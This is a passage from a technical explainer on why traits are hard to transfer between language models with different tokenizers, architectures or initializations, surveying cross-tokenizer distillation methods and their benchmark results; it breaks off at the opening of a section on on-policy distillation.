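# Compatibility barriers to transferring traits between language models with different tokenizers, architectures or initializations

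## How language models come to be incompatible

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its abilities depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training also gives a model traits, which are stable properties of behaviour such as a skill at arithmetic, a preference, a habit of refusing certain requests, or a flaw. Developers and researchers can copy a trait from one model into another by training the second model on the first one's output probabilities or generated text, by adding a ready-made change to the second model's weights, or by altering the numbers it computes internally while it runs. Each method requires the two models to have something in common. A compatibility barrier is a mismatch between them that makes the method fail or require extra work. These mismatches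 come from ordinary decisions about how to build and train a model.

### One sentence through a model

Before a language model's network processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary V, which is the set of all possible tokens, and a function T that maps any text to a sequence of entries from V. Both vary between models. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that one vocabulary may contain "dogs" as a single token while another has only "dog" and "s". OpenAI's GPT-4 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7", while Alibaba's Qwen 3 makes each digit a separate token. The sentence "The dogs barked 1337 times" would therefore become six tokens with a tokenizer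 that keeps "dogs" whole and groups digits, and nine with one that does neither.

Every token has an integer ID, and the ID selects one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token inside the network. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes information between token positions, a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position, and both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. The vectors that the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score z for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

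p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program running the model picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Language models differ most visibly in their vocabularies. The fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared range from 259 entries, for a model that works on raw bytes, to about 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. Models whose vectors have the same length can still have different vocabularies. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B both use vectors of 2,560 numbers, but *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 262,144 vocabulary entries for the first and 248,320 for the second. Even vocabularies of the same size can be incompatible, because entry number 5,000 may be a different string in each.

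The shape of the weights differs too. Each weight has a position in a matrix of fixed size in a particular layer, and models of similar size can have different numbers of layers: *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 34 for Ministral-3-8B and 42 for Gemma-2-9B. A shared family name (the name under which one developer releases a group of models) is only a partial guide to compatibility. Vocabulary size stays nearly constant within a family, according to figures in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026); all three Llama 2 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, have 32,000 entries. But the number of layers can vary within a family, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36, more than the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Models from different families can also share a tokenizer. Meta's OPT models reuse the tokenizer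 from OpenAI's GPT-2, although published tables give 50,272 entries for OPT and 50,257 for GPT-2. Such counts can include reserved or padded entries, so a small difference need not mean a different tokenizer.

The third difference is in the coordinates models use for their activations, which no specification sheet lists. Even if two models have the same tokenizer and the same shape, the 300th number in an activation vector may represent one thing in the first model and something unrelated in the second. The coordinates differ because the models start training from different initializations.

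### Initialization, base models and distillation

A network's initialization is the set of weights it has before a given stage of training. Before pretraining, the long first stage in which the network learns to predict text, a developer fills the weight matrices with random numbers determined by a random seed. Pretraining produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further, usually for much less time, on narrower material such as dialogues or medical questions, with the base model's weights as the initialization. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model therefore share an initialization, but two base models pretrained from different seeds do not, even if the same developer used the same code and data for both.

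Distillation is a different kind of training, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose that after "The dogs" the teacher gives "barked" a probability of 0.5 and "slept" 0.3, and spreads the rest over other tokens. A hard label is the single token the teacher happened to sample, say "slept". A soft label is the whole distribution. With soft labels, the usual training objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student, summed over the tokens t of the vocabulary:

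D = Σ_t p_teacher(t) · log( p_teacher(t) / p_student(t) )

Each term in the distillation loss compares the teacher's probability for a token with the student's probability for the same token. If the student's vocabulary lacks the token "dogs", the student has no probability to compare with the teacher's, and the sum is undefined. Hard labels avoid this problem because the teacher's sampled tokens can be converted back into plain text, which the student's tokenizer then splits into its own tokens.

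Hard labels are still useful, but they carry less information than soft labels. In 32-bit numbers, a soft label over the 128,256 entries of Llama 3.2's vocabulary takes up about 4.1 million bits at every position, while a token ID takes 17. Most of those bits describe tokens with almost no chance of occurring, so the practical gap is far smaller. *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) replaced the vocabulary of Pythia, an open series of models from the research group EleutherAI, with that of a stronger model so that soft labels became usable. Training on soft labels then beat training on the teacher's text by 4.4% on the same corpus, using 235 million tokens.

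### Equal behaviour, unequal weights

Two networks can behave identically but have different coordinates, as a very small example shows. Each network takes one number x and feeds it to two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds the results. Network B below is network A with its two hidden units swapped, along with their weights.

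| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B (units swapped) | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always returns zero. This happens because averaging combines the unit that responds to positive numbers with the one that responds to negative numbers, and their input weights cancel.

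The same thing holds for a hidden layer of any size. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the layer, W₂ the matrix out of it, σ the function that each unit applies, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. Replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each unit separately, reordering before or after it makes no difference, and PᵀP is the identity, so

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

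Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of n units has n! orderings. For a plain network with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of equivalent versions at about 10^3498. The upper estimate for atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Which version training reaches depends only on the random seed.

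Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, allow rotations as well as reorderings. If Q is a rotation, one can replace the residual stream h with hQ and every matrix W that reads from it with QᵀW, and the product is unchanged because hQQᵀW = hW. The matrices that write into the stream must rotate too. *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, a common normalization step, commutes with such a rotation, so the whole model computes exactly the same function. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that the function changes if the matrices are not adjusted to compensate. A rotation can mix every coordinate with every other, so there is a continuum of equivalent versions and no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same one.

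In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, with the same tokenizer, shape and training text, and blended their weights. They measured the loss barrier, the largest amount by which a blend's prediction error exceeds the correspondingly weighted average of the two originals' errors. Plain blending gave a barrier of 4.35. Aligning one model to the other first by learned reorderings alone reduced the barrier to 1.58, and also allowing a rotation of the residual stream reduced it to 0.41. About nine tenths of the barrier therefore came from the models using different internal coordinates. The rest may reflect a real difference in what they learned, or the search may have missed the best alignment. The models had only six layers, so the result is limited evidence about alignment at the size of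 commercial systems.

Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly escape the problem. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks by their weights, attributes this partly to pretraining having already fixed the arrangement of the units. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, likewise describe the base model as anchoring each hidden unit to a particular role, which fine-tuning then preserves. They also give a bound. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies, the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their separate losses by at most

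(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, which keeps the bound small. The guarantee weakens with the square of the distance, though, so a common ancestor gives less protection after long and aggressive retraining. Networks A and B in the table lie a distance of 4 apart in weight space despite being the same function.

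### Comparing, reusing and translating

Claims that two models are "compatible" or have "the same features" often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether researchers can find matching parts in the two models. The second is whether an object from one model works unchanged in the other. The third is whether it works after repair, either through a translation fitted on data or through retraining.

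The comparison succeeds in the toy networks because A's first unit and B's second respond identically to every input. But reusing A's output weights on B's hidden units gives 2 instead of 6 at x = 2, and 6 instead of 2 at x = −2. Swapping the two output weights corrects both results.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found the same pattern in nine Pythia models of 70 million parameters that EleutherAI had pretrained from different seeds. McCann compared their sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, or features. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart in another model's dictionary, by a fairly lenient threshold of similarity. Yet from the third layer onwards, an autoencoder from one model, applied unchanged to another's activations, did worse than predicting the average activation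 every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models on one batch of activations, the autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance, depending on the layer.

The fitted rotations looked statistically like random ones. This makes the 99% figure hard to understand, because a random rotation should have scrambled the dictionaries' directions too. The two reconstruction tests are the more reliable part of the result. Even after the rotation, the activity of individual features in the two models correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.44 on average, so a translation can rebuild the activations as a whole and still translate individual features poorly.

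Unlike direct reuse, a fitted translation also requires access to the internals of both models and running both on the same text. When the models differ in shape as well, the translation cannot be a rotation, because that requires spaces of equal size. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* that layer counts and matrix sizes do not correspond across models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and that even modules with the same role may express their updates in different coordinates.

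These differences affect the methods of transferring a trait at different points. Transfer through text seems to require the least compatibility between models, although subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that appears unrelated to it, makes this less clear.

| Route | What passes between the models | What it appears at first sight to require |
|---|---|---|
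| Output probabilities | Soft labels from the teacher | The same tokenizer |
| Weight updates | A change in weights, such as a LoRA adapter (a small low-rank update trained on top of a frozen base model) | The same weight shapes and the same base model |
| Generated data | Text that the teacher wrote | A language that both models can process |
| Activations | An internal direction, such as a steering vector, which shifts behaviour towards a trait when added to the activations | Vectors of the same length in the same coordinates |

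## Distilling token probabilities across different tokenizers

A developer who wants to improve Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B by distillation has a choice of teachers. Llama-3.2-3B has the same tokenizer but averages only 39.6% on five tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. On the same tests, *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 64.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and 60.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The tokenizers of these two stronger models split text differently from those of Llama and Google's Gemma models, so the usual distillation loss does not work with them as teachers.

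### Two assumptions in the usual loss

Averaged over a text of L tokens, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss becomes

L_KD = (1/L) Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x_<t) · log( p_T(v | x_<t) / p_S(v | x_<t) )

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, v runs over the vocabulary, and x_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The inner sum works only if both vocabularies have the same entries. The outer sum adds a second assumption, that both tokenizers cut the text in the same places, so that position t follows the same characters in each model.

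The vocabulary assumption fails more badly for some pairs of models than for others. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen's vocabulary has a counterpart for 85% of the entries in Llama's but only 36% of those in Gemma's, which is about twice as large. Adding the missing tokens to the student's list with probability zero does not help, because the formula then divides by zero.

Token boundaries differ less often. Yang and colleagues grouped the tokens of running text into the smallest chunks that begin and end at the same character for both tokenizers. For Qwen and Llama, 98% of the chunks contained one token from each tokenizer. When Gemma was the student, the share was about 90% with either teacher.

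The remaining chunks are harder to handle. Suppose that the teacher's tokenizer cuts the word "distillation" into two tokens and the student's cuts it into three, and that the models give these tokens the following probabilities:

| Model | Tokens, each with its probability given the text before it | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | "dist" 0.5, "illation" 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Student | "di" 0.4, "still" 0.5, "ation" 0.9 | 0.18 |

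None of the five token probabilities has a counterpart in the other model. The teacher's 0.8, for example, is the probability of "illation" after "dist", and the student has no token boundary after "dist". The two models share a token boundary only at the end of the word, so only the products, 0.40 and 0.18, are comparable.

To find such chunks, Yang and colleagues start at a shared boundary and repeatedly extend whichever side ends earlier. Here "di" ends before "dist", so the student's side gains "still". The teacher's side now ends earlier, so it gains "illation". The student's side then gains "ation", and both sides end at the same point. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same kind of grouping for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

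### Matching by rank or by spelling

An early method avoids matching tokens altogether. Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, proposed Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), which borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Ordinarily the cost of moving probability depends on where it starts and ends, so a move from "cat" to "kitten" might be cheaper than one from "cat" to "carburettor". With no known relation between the two vocabularies, Boizard and colleagues set every cost to 1. The problem then reduces to sorting each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and comparing them rank by rank:

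L_ULD = Σ_t Σ_i | p_T^(i) − p_S^(i) |

Here p^(i) is the i-th largest probability at position t, and zeros fill up the shorter list.

Sorting the probabilities discards which token each one belongs to. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 while the student gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7, both sorted lists read 0.7, 0.3 and the ULD loss is zero, whereas the KL loss would be 0.34. ULD therefore also needs the ordinary next-token loss, so that the student learns from the text which token comes next and from the teacher how concentrated its probabilities should be. The original form of ULD also ignores token boundaries. It compares the teacher's tenth token with the student's tenth token, so if the tokenizers split one word into different numbers of tokens, every later comparison is misaligned.

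Even this reduced signal helped somewhat. Boizard and colleagues trained students of 350 to 560 million parameters on answers written by two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. On the reading test SQuAD, adding ULD raised the students' average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 72.0 to 74.3. On dialogue summaries, the gain was about one point. For one teacher-student pair, training with ULD on half of the teacher's text worked better than training without it on all of the text.

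*Multi-Level Optimal Transport for Universal Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation on Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiLevelOT, which makes the comparison stricter by using one ordering of the vocabulary for a whole sequence, whereas ULD sorts again at every position. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at one position and 0.2 and 0.8 at another, and the student swaps the probabilities at the first position but matches the teacher at the second. ULD's loss is still zero. With one ordering for both positions, pairing "cat" with "cat" leaves a total difference of 0.8 and pairing "cat" with "dog" leaves 1.2, so the loss is above zero either way. A student that swapped the two words' probabilities at every position would still add nothing to this part of the loss.

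MultiLevelOT also keeps only the 50 highest-ranked entries, as the rest are mostly near zero. Another loss term lets a student position match a teacher position with a different index, which compensates for some of the boundary errors. With Llama 2 as the teacher and correct answers in the training data, three small students averaged an F1 of 61.0 on a question-answering test with MultiLevelOT and 59.3 with ULD. Training on the correct answers alone gave 58.4, so MultiLevelOT added only 2.6 points.

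Another approach, MinED, matches tokens by spelling. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mapping each student token to the teacher token at the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest single-character changes. This works for tokens that differ only in how they mark a space, but for others it ignores meaning, since "cat" and "car" are one edit apart. Setup also takes a lot of computation because it requires the distance between every pair of tokens, about 19 billion pairs for Llama's and Qwen's vocabularies. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, MinED scored 58.6, barely above training without the teacher.

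### Comparing whole chunks

Approximate Likelihood Matching (ALM), the method that *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* introduced in 2025, works directly with products such as 0.40 and 0.18. A KL loss over chunks would need the probability of every possible chunk, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore reduces the outcomes to two: the chunk that actually occurs in the text, and everything else. For each aligned chunk the loss is

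f( p_T^(1/τ) ‖ p_S^(1/τ) ) + f( 1 − p_T^(1/τ) ‖ 1 − p_S^(1/τ) )

where f is a measure of divergence such as KL and τ is a temperature that adjusts the scale of the probabilities. For "distillation", with KL and τ = 1, this is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.18) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.82), or about 0.13.

The comparison is valid, but it discards the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. If the teacher assigned most of the remaining 0.6 to "distilling", the student would learn nothing about that from this chunk, because the teacher provides one number per chunk instead of the one per vocabulary entry that an ordinary soft label provides.

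The chunk probabilities also contain a subtler error called tokenization bias. If a vocabulary contains "World" as one token, the sequence "Hello", "Worl" implies that the next letter is not "d", because the tokenizer would otherwise have used "World". The same sequence does not rule out "d" for a model whose vocabulary lacks "World". ALM corrects for this bias at the end of a chunk by multiplying the chunk's probability by the probability that a space, line break or similar separator follows. It does not correct bias in the preceding text.

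The main test of ALM as a way to pass on a skill used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model specialized in mathematics as the teacher and Gemma 2 2B as the student. All the students trained on the same worked solutions, and the scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of the Gemma student | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 51.7 |
| MinED | 49.8 |
| ALM | 52.6 |
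| ALM plus next-token loss | 53.3 |
| Teacher, for reference | 74.6 |

MinED did worse than training on the text alone, so a bad mapping can outweigh the benefit of soft labels. ALM's best gain over text-only training was 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each score. The student learned most of its mathematics from the worked solutions, which don't require compatible tokenizers.

### Splitting the vocabulary and projecting it

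GOLD, which Carlos Miguel Patiño and colleagues published in 2025, keeps more of the soft label than ULD does. It divides the vocabulary into tokens that both models have and tokens that only one has. It applies the KL loss to the shared tokens and ULD's rank matching to the others, so it discards token identity only for the unshared tokens.

That part can contain the tokens that matter most. Llama has a single token for each of the 1,100 two-digit and three-digit numerals, while Qwen splits numbers into digits, so none of the 1,100 is shared. Sreenivas and colleagues identified two harmful effects. Rank matching pairs a numeral such as "201" with whatever unrelated token has a similar rank. The KL term on the shared tokens also lowers the student's probability for all the others. To see why, let z_u be the student's score for an unshared token u. The derivative of the shared-token loss with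 respect to z_u is

p_S(u) · Σ_shared p_T(v)

and this is never negative. Every training step therefore pushes the score of u down, whatever the teacher predicts.

In their experiment, Llama-3.2-1B solved 5.7% of the grade-school math problems in the benchmark GSM8K before any training. After distillation with GOLD from a Qwen teacher that solves 84.6%, it solved only 2.6%, whereas training on the same text without a teacher gave 10.3%. Yang and colleagues later ran GOLD on the same pair of models with a different divergence and got 11.7%, still below the 14.7% they measured without a teacher, so the size of the damage depends on the set-up. With Gemma as the student, GOLD reduced the score on a Python programming test to zero for both teachers. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happened because Gemma's vocabulary lacks several tokens that combine punctuation or spaces with line breaks,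 which Python programs depend on.

X-Token, the method of Sreenivas and colleagues, replaces the split with a table W that translates student tokens into teacher tokens. If a student token has an exact counterpart, the table entry is 1. Otherwise the teacher's tokenizer cuts the student token into pieces, and the pieces receive the weights 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. "201" thus becomes 0.9 of "2", 0.09 of "0" and 0.009 of "1". After keeping at most four pieces and rescaling the weights to sum to 1, X-Token computes the student's probability for a teacher token t as

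p̃_S(t) ∝ Σ_s W[s, t] · p_S(s)

and applies the KL loss to p_T and p̃_S. The first piece gets most of the weight because the teacher predicts it directly from the text that both models have already read. The price is detail inside the number. The entries for "201" and "209" differ only in the last 0.9% of their weight, so the projected loss hardly distinguishes them, and the student must learn the last digit from the text.

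This version is called P-KL. A second version, H-KL, keeps GOLD's split but admits near matches to the shared set, such as the student's "Hundreds" with the teacher's "Hund". Neither is better for every pair. After 30,000 training steps the Llama student had these averages on five benchmarks:

| Training of Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen teacher | Phi teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | 36.8 | 38.3 |
| GOLD | 35.0 | 38.7 |
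| X-Token, P-KL | 38.9 | 37.5 |
| X-Token, H-KL | 35.3 | 39.2 |

Phi's tokenizer keeps the numerals whole, as Llama's does, so with Phi as the teacher the split does little harm and exact pairs give a sharper signal. To choose a version, a developer has to know in advance which tokens are important for the task and check which of them the two vocabularies share.

X-Token's advantage appears mainly in model pairs whose vocabularies contain different numerals. In shorter runs of 5,000 steps, it beat GOLD by 6.2 points with a Qwen teacher and a student from the OLMo family, whose numerals are also missing from Qwen's vocabulary. The gain was only 0.04 points with Phi and Llama, and 0.1 with Qwen and Gemma. P-KL requires a modest amount of extra computation, taking 27% more time per step than ordinary distillation.

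### Common-Support Distillation

Common-Support Distillation (CSD), which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, combines ALM's chunks with a fuller list of alternatives. For each chunk it builds a set of events that both models can assign a probability to, and adds one residual event for everything else. The form of the set depends on the chunk:

- If both sides have one token, the events are all the tokens that the two vocabularies share.
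- If one side has a single token and the other has several, CSD fixes all but the last of the several tokens and varies the last. Suppose the text contains "120", which is one token for Llama and three for Qwen. The two models can then compare the ten numbers from 120 to 129, because Qwen has already computed the probability of every possible digit after "1" and "2".
- If both sides have several tokens, as with "distillation" above, CSD keeps only the chunk that occurred. It then compares 0.40 with 0.18 and 0.60 with 0.82, exactly as ALM does.

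The residual event also removes GOLD's constant downward push. Let r_T and r_S be the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the residual. With the KL loss, the derivative for an unshared token u becomes

p_S(u) · (1 − r_T / r_S)

This is negative when the teacher gives the residual more probability than the student does, and training then raises the token's score. CSD still discards information about how the teacher divides probability within the residual. In the example, the residual contains "130" along with every word in the language, because the second digit of "130" differs from the one in the text.

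Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two students and two teachers, with the same data and number of training steps for each student. The figures are averages over five benchmarks and are not comparable with those in *X-Token*, where one of the benchmarks was different.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| More text, no teacher | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Same-tokenizer teacher | 31.0 | 26.5 |
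| Qwen teacher, best earlier method | 32.5 (X-Token) | 27.0 (X-Token) |
| Qwen teacher, CSD | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Phi teacher, best earlier method | 35.2 (X-Token) | 27.2 (ALM) |
| Phi teacher, CSD | 35.8 | 29.0 |

CSD had the highest average in all four pairings, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Its consistency may matter more in practice. CSD used the same loss for every pair and never did worse than training without a teacher, whereas X-Token with Phi and Gemma averaged 23.6, which is below that baseline.

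In an ablation, Yang and colleagues kept only the observed sequence for every chunk with unequal boundaries. The Llama student lost 0.3 points with Qwen and 0.6 with Phi, but still scored 1.7 and 2.7 points above ALM, respectively. Most of the improvement over ALM therefore seems to come from the ordinary one-to-one chunks, where CSD compares thousands of shared tokens and ALM compares one. ALM also used a different divergence and temperature, which may explain part of the improvement.

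Few of those thousands of tokens matter. Keeping only the teacher's 128 most probable tokens at each position lowered the average from 33.8 to 33.6 and halved the time per training step. With 16 tokens, the average was still 33.3.

CSD also worked on larger students. With Phi-4-14B as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.0 on four tests after CSD, compared with 54.8 after ALM and 54.6 after training without a teacher. Yang and colleagues did not run X-Token at this size. CSD and X-Token come from overlapping teams at Nvidia, and each outperformed its rivals in its own team's experiments, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Rankings have differed between laboratories. ALM beat training on text alone in the paper that introduced it, but did slightly worse than text-only training in a later test by another group.

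### How much of the barrier remains

CSD with a teacher that used a different tokenizer beat distillation from a teacher with the student's own tokenizer in all four pairings, by 2.9 to 4.9 points for the Llama student and 1.2 to 2.4 for the Gemma student. But the teachers with different tokenizers were much stronger, averaging 60 and 65, compared with 39.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 45.9 for its Gemma counterpart. The gains therefore don't show that the tokenizer barrier has gone. Llama-3.2-3B was also a weak baseline, since distilling from it improved the student by only 0.2 points over training with no teacher.

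The comparison shows that a much stronger teacher helps the student more than the tokenizer mismatch hurts it, which is the relevant fact for a developer choosing a teacher. Measuring the harm from the mismatch itself would require two equally good teachers that differ only in their tokenizers. The gap between the best Llama student, at 35.8, and its Phi teacher, at 60.3, does not measure that harm either, because the students are much smaller than their teachers and a student that shares its teacher's tokenizer also scores well below it.

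*ACTD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer, though accidental, comparison. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One teacher was a reasoning model built on Llama, with a different vocabulary. Another was a reasoning model built on Qwen, with the same vocabulary as the student except for special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn. The Qwen-based teacher was stronger, averaging 56.5 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.0 for the Llama-based teacher.

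| Method | Teacher with a different vocabulary | Teacher with the student's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | 22.9 | 24.2 |
| ALM | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| ACTD | 27.8 | 26.9 |

The teacher in the right-hand column had a clear advantage only under ULD, even though it was both stronger and compatible with the student's vocabulary. If the vocabulary mismatch were still a large obstacle, that teacher should have had a clear advantage under the other methods too. This suggests that the better methods lose little performance to the mismatch, but the evidence is tentative because the differences are small and the runs lasted just 300 steps.

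ACTD keeps only the teacher's 128 most probable tokens, maps each to a student token or to the first piece of one, and trains the student to match their probabilities. A second loss term pushes the student's probability for all other tokens towards zero. Zhang and colleagues motivated this design by showing that translating teacher distributions into the student's vocabulary and back did not recover the originals. Much of the distortion came from the many improbable tokens, whose small probabilities add up after mapping. Using the full vocabulary instead of 128 tokens lowered the score from 27.8 to 25.9.

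ACTD also scored 27.8, against 26.7 for ordinary KL distillation from Qwen3-8B, which has a compatible tokenizer. This 1.1-point lead is weak evidence about tokenizers because the teachers differed and ACTD also shortened the reasoning in its training text, which alone raised scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

A student's performance depends on more than the teacher's quality. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Phi produced better Llama and Gemma students than Qwen did, although Qwen has higher scores. Shared numerals cannot fully explain this, because Phi shares them with Llama but not with Gemma. All of these tests measure skills, but Boizard and colleagues warn that distillation may also pass on a teacher's biases, which benchmark averages would not reveal.

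### Giving the student a new tokenizer

A developer can also remove the mismatch by replacing the student's tokenizer with the teacher's. The ordinary KL loss then applies. The middle layers can stay as they are, but the embedding table and output matrix have one row per vocabulary entry, so the new entries need new rows.

Tokens that exist in both vocabularies can keep their old rows. For the others, *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a common method, which splits each new token with the old tokenizer and averages the rows of the pieces. *TokAlign*, by Li and colleagues, instead splits the same corpus of about a billion tokens with both tokenizers and learns a vector for each token from the tokens that occur near it. Each new token then receives the row of the old token with the most similar vector. Training first adjusts only the embedding table and output matrix, so that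 the newly assigned rows do not disrupt the rest of the network, and then adjusts all the weights.

How the new rows are initialized makes a large difference to performance. Li and colleagues moved Pythia 1B, which averages 49.6 on six benchmarks, to Gemma's vocabulary, only 6% of which is also in Pythia's. After 5,000 training steps, the model scored 48.4 with rows initialized by *TokAlign* and 35.6 with randomly initialized ones. Across several models and vocabularies, *TokAlign* kept about 98% of the original performance, with better results where the vocabularies overlapped more. Adapting the 1B model took about 100 GPU-hours in total.

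Soft labels do not always help, even when the vocabularies are compatible. Fine-tuning the original Pythia 1B directly on the training examples raised its average to 53.1. Soft labels after the change of vocabulary gave an average of 55.4 with a Llama 3 teacher and 54.0 with a Qwen2 teacher, but only 49.9 with a Gemma teacher.

ALM offers another way to change a tokenizer, by using the model as its own teacher. The original model, with its old tokenizer, scores a text, and a copy with the new tokenizer learns to give the same chunks the same probabilities. The aim is to preserve what the model already does, so the ordinary next-token loss is unnecessary and can even be harmful. The runs in the ALM paper used roughly 0.6 billion training tokens and gave these averages over seven benchmarks:

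| Model and new tokenizer | Original | Next-token training | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, to Qwen2 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, to Qwen2 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, to bytes | 58.0 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, to bytes | 59.3 | 52.6 | 52.0 |

The losses were uneven across tests. Llama's average fell by 0.7 points with the Qwen2 tokenizer entirely because its score on a set of Chinese examination questions dropped from 40.2 to 33.3. Its average on the other six tests rose slightly. Gemma lost most on following instructions, where its score fell from 62.5 to 53.2. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) reports a similar weakness for a method that compares the two models' predictions byte by byte. When this method was used to move Llama 3.2 3B to the Qwen2 tokenizer, the new model came close to the original on tests of knowledge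 and physical common sense but not on following instructions. A change of tokenizer can therefore preserve much of a model's knowledge and still damage particular traits.

Moving to bytes reduces performance more because the model has to process text in much smaller units. Adding the next-token loss to ALM helped in this setting, giving averages of 51.3 for Gemma and 53.5 for Llama.

Developers replace tokenizers in released models. For example, the developers of the Polish model family Bielik v3 switched to a tokenizer better suited to Polish. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) names catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during the change, as the main risk. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* cites earlier findings that a full replacement needs extensive further pretraining to avoid losing quality. It studies adding and removing individual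 tokens instead, and leaves open which strategy is better.

Changing a tokenizer seems to take little training compared with a full distillation run. The 1B experiments with CSD processed about 94 billion tokens, more than 150 times the number used to change a tokenizer with ALM. Neither Sreenivas and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of giving the student Qwen's tokenizer first and then distilling with the ordinary KL loss. That experiment would also come closer to measuring how much the tokenizer mismatch still hurts distillation.

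However, a replacement makes the student compatible with only one vocabulary, so a developer who wants to combine teachers from several families still needs a loss that works across tokenizers. Sreenivas and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B together and reached an average of 40.5, compared with 39.2 from Phi alone and 38.4 from the Llama teacher alone. Phi and Qwen together reached only 38.5, so adding a second strong teacher does not always help.

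## On-policy distillation between model families

Most of the methods above train a student on existing text. When the student later writes its own answers, it makes mistakes that this text does not contain, and an early mistake can lead it into situations it was not trained on. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the teacher score each token of the student's own writing. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and MiMo among the models trained with this technique. The technique normally requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, which usually limits the teacher to the student's own model family.

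### Why every token needs its own score

The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models in the earlier formula. At position t it is

D_rev = Σ_v p_S(v | x_<t) · log( p_S(v | x_<t) / p_T(v | x_<t) )

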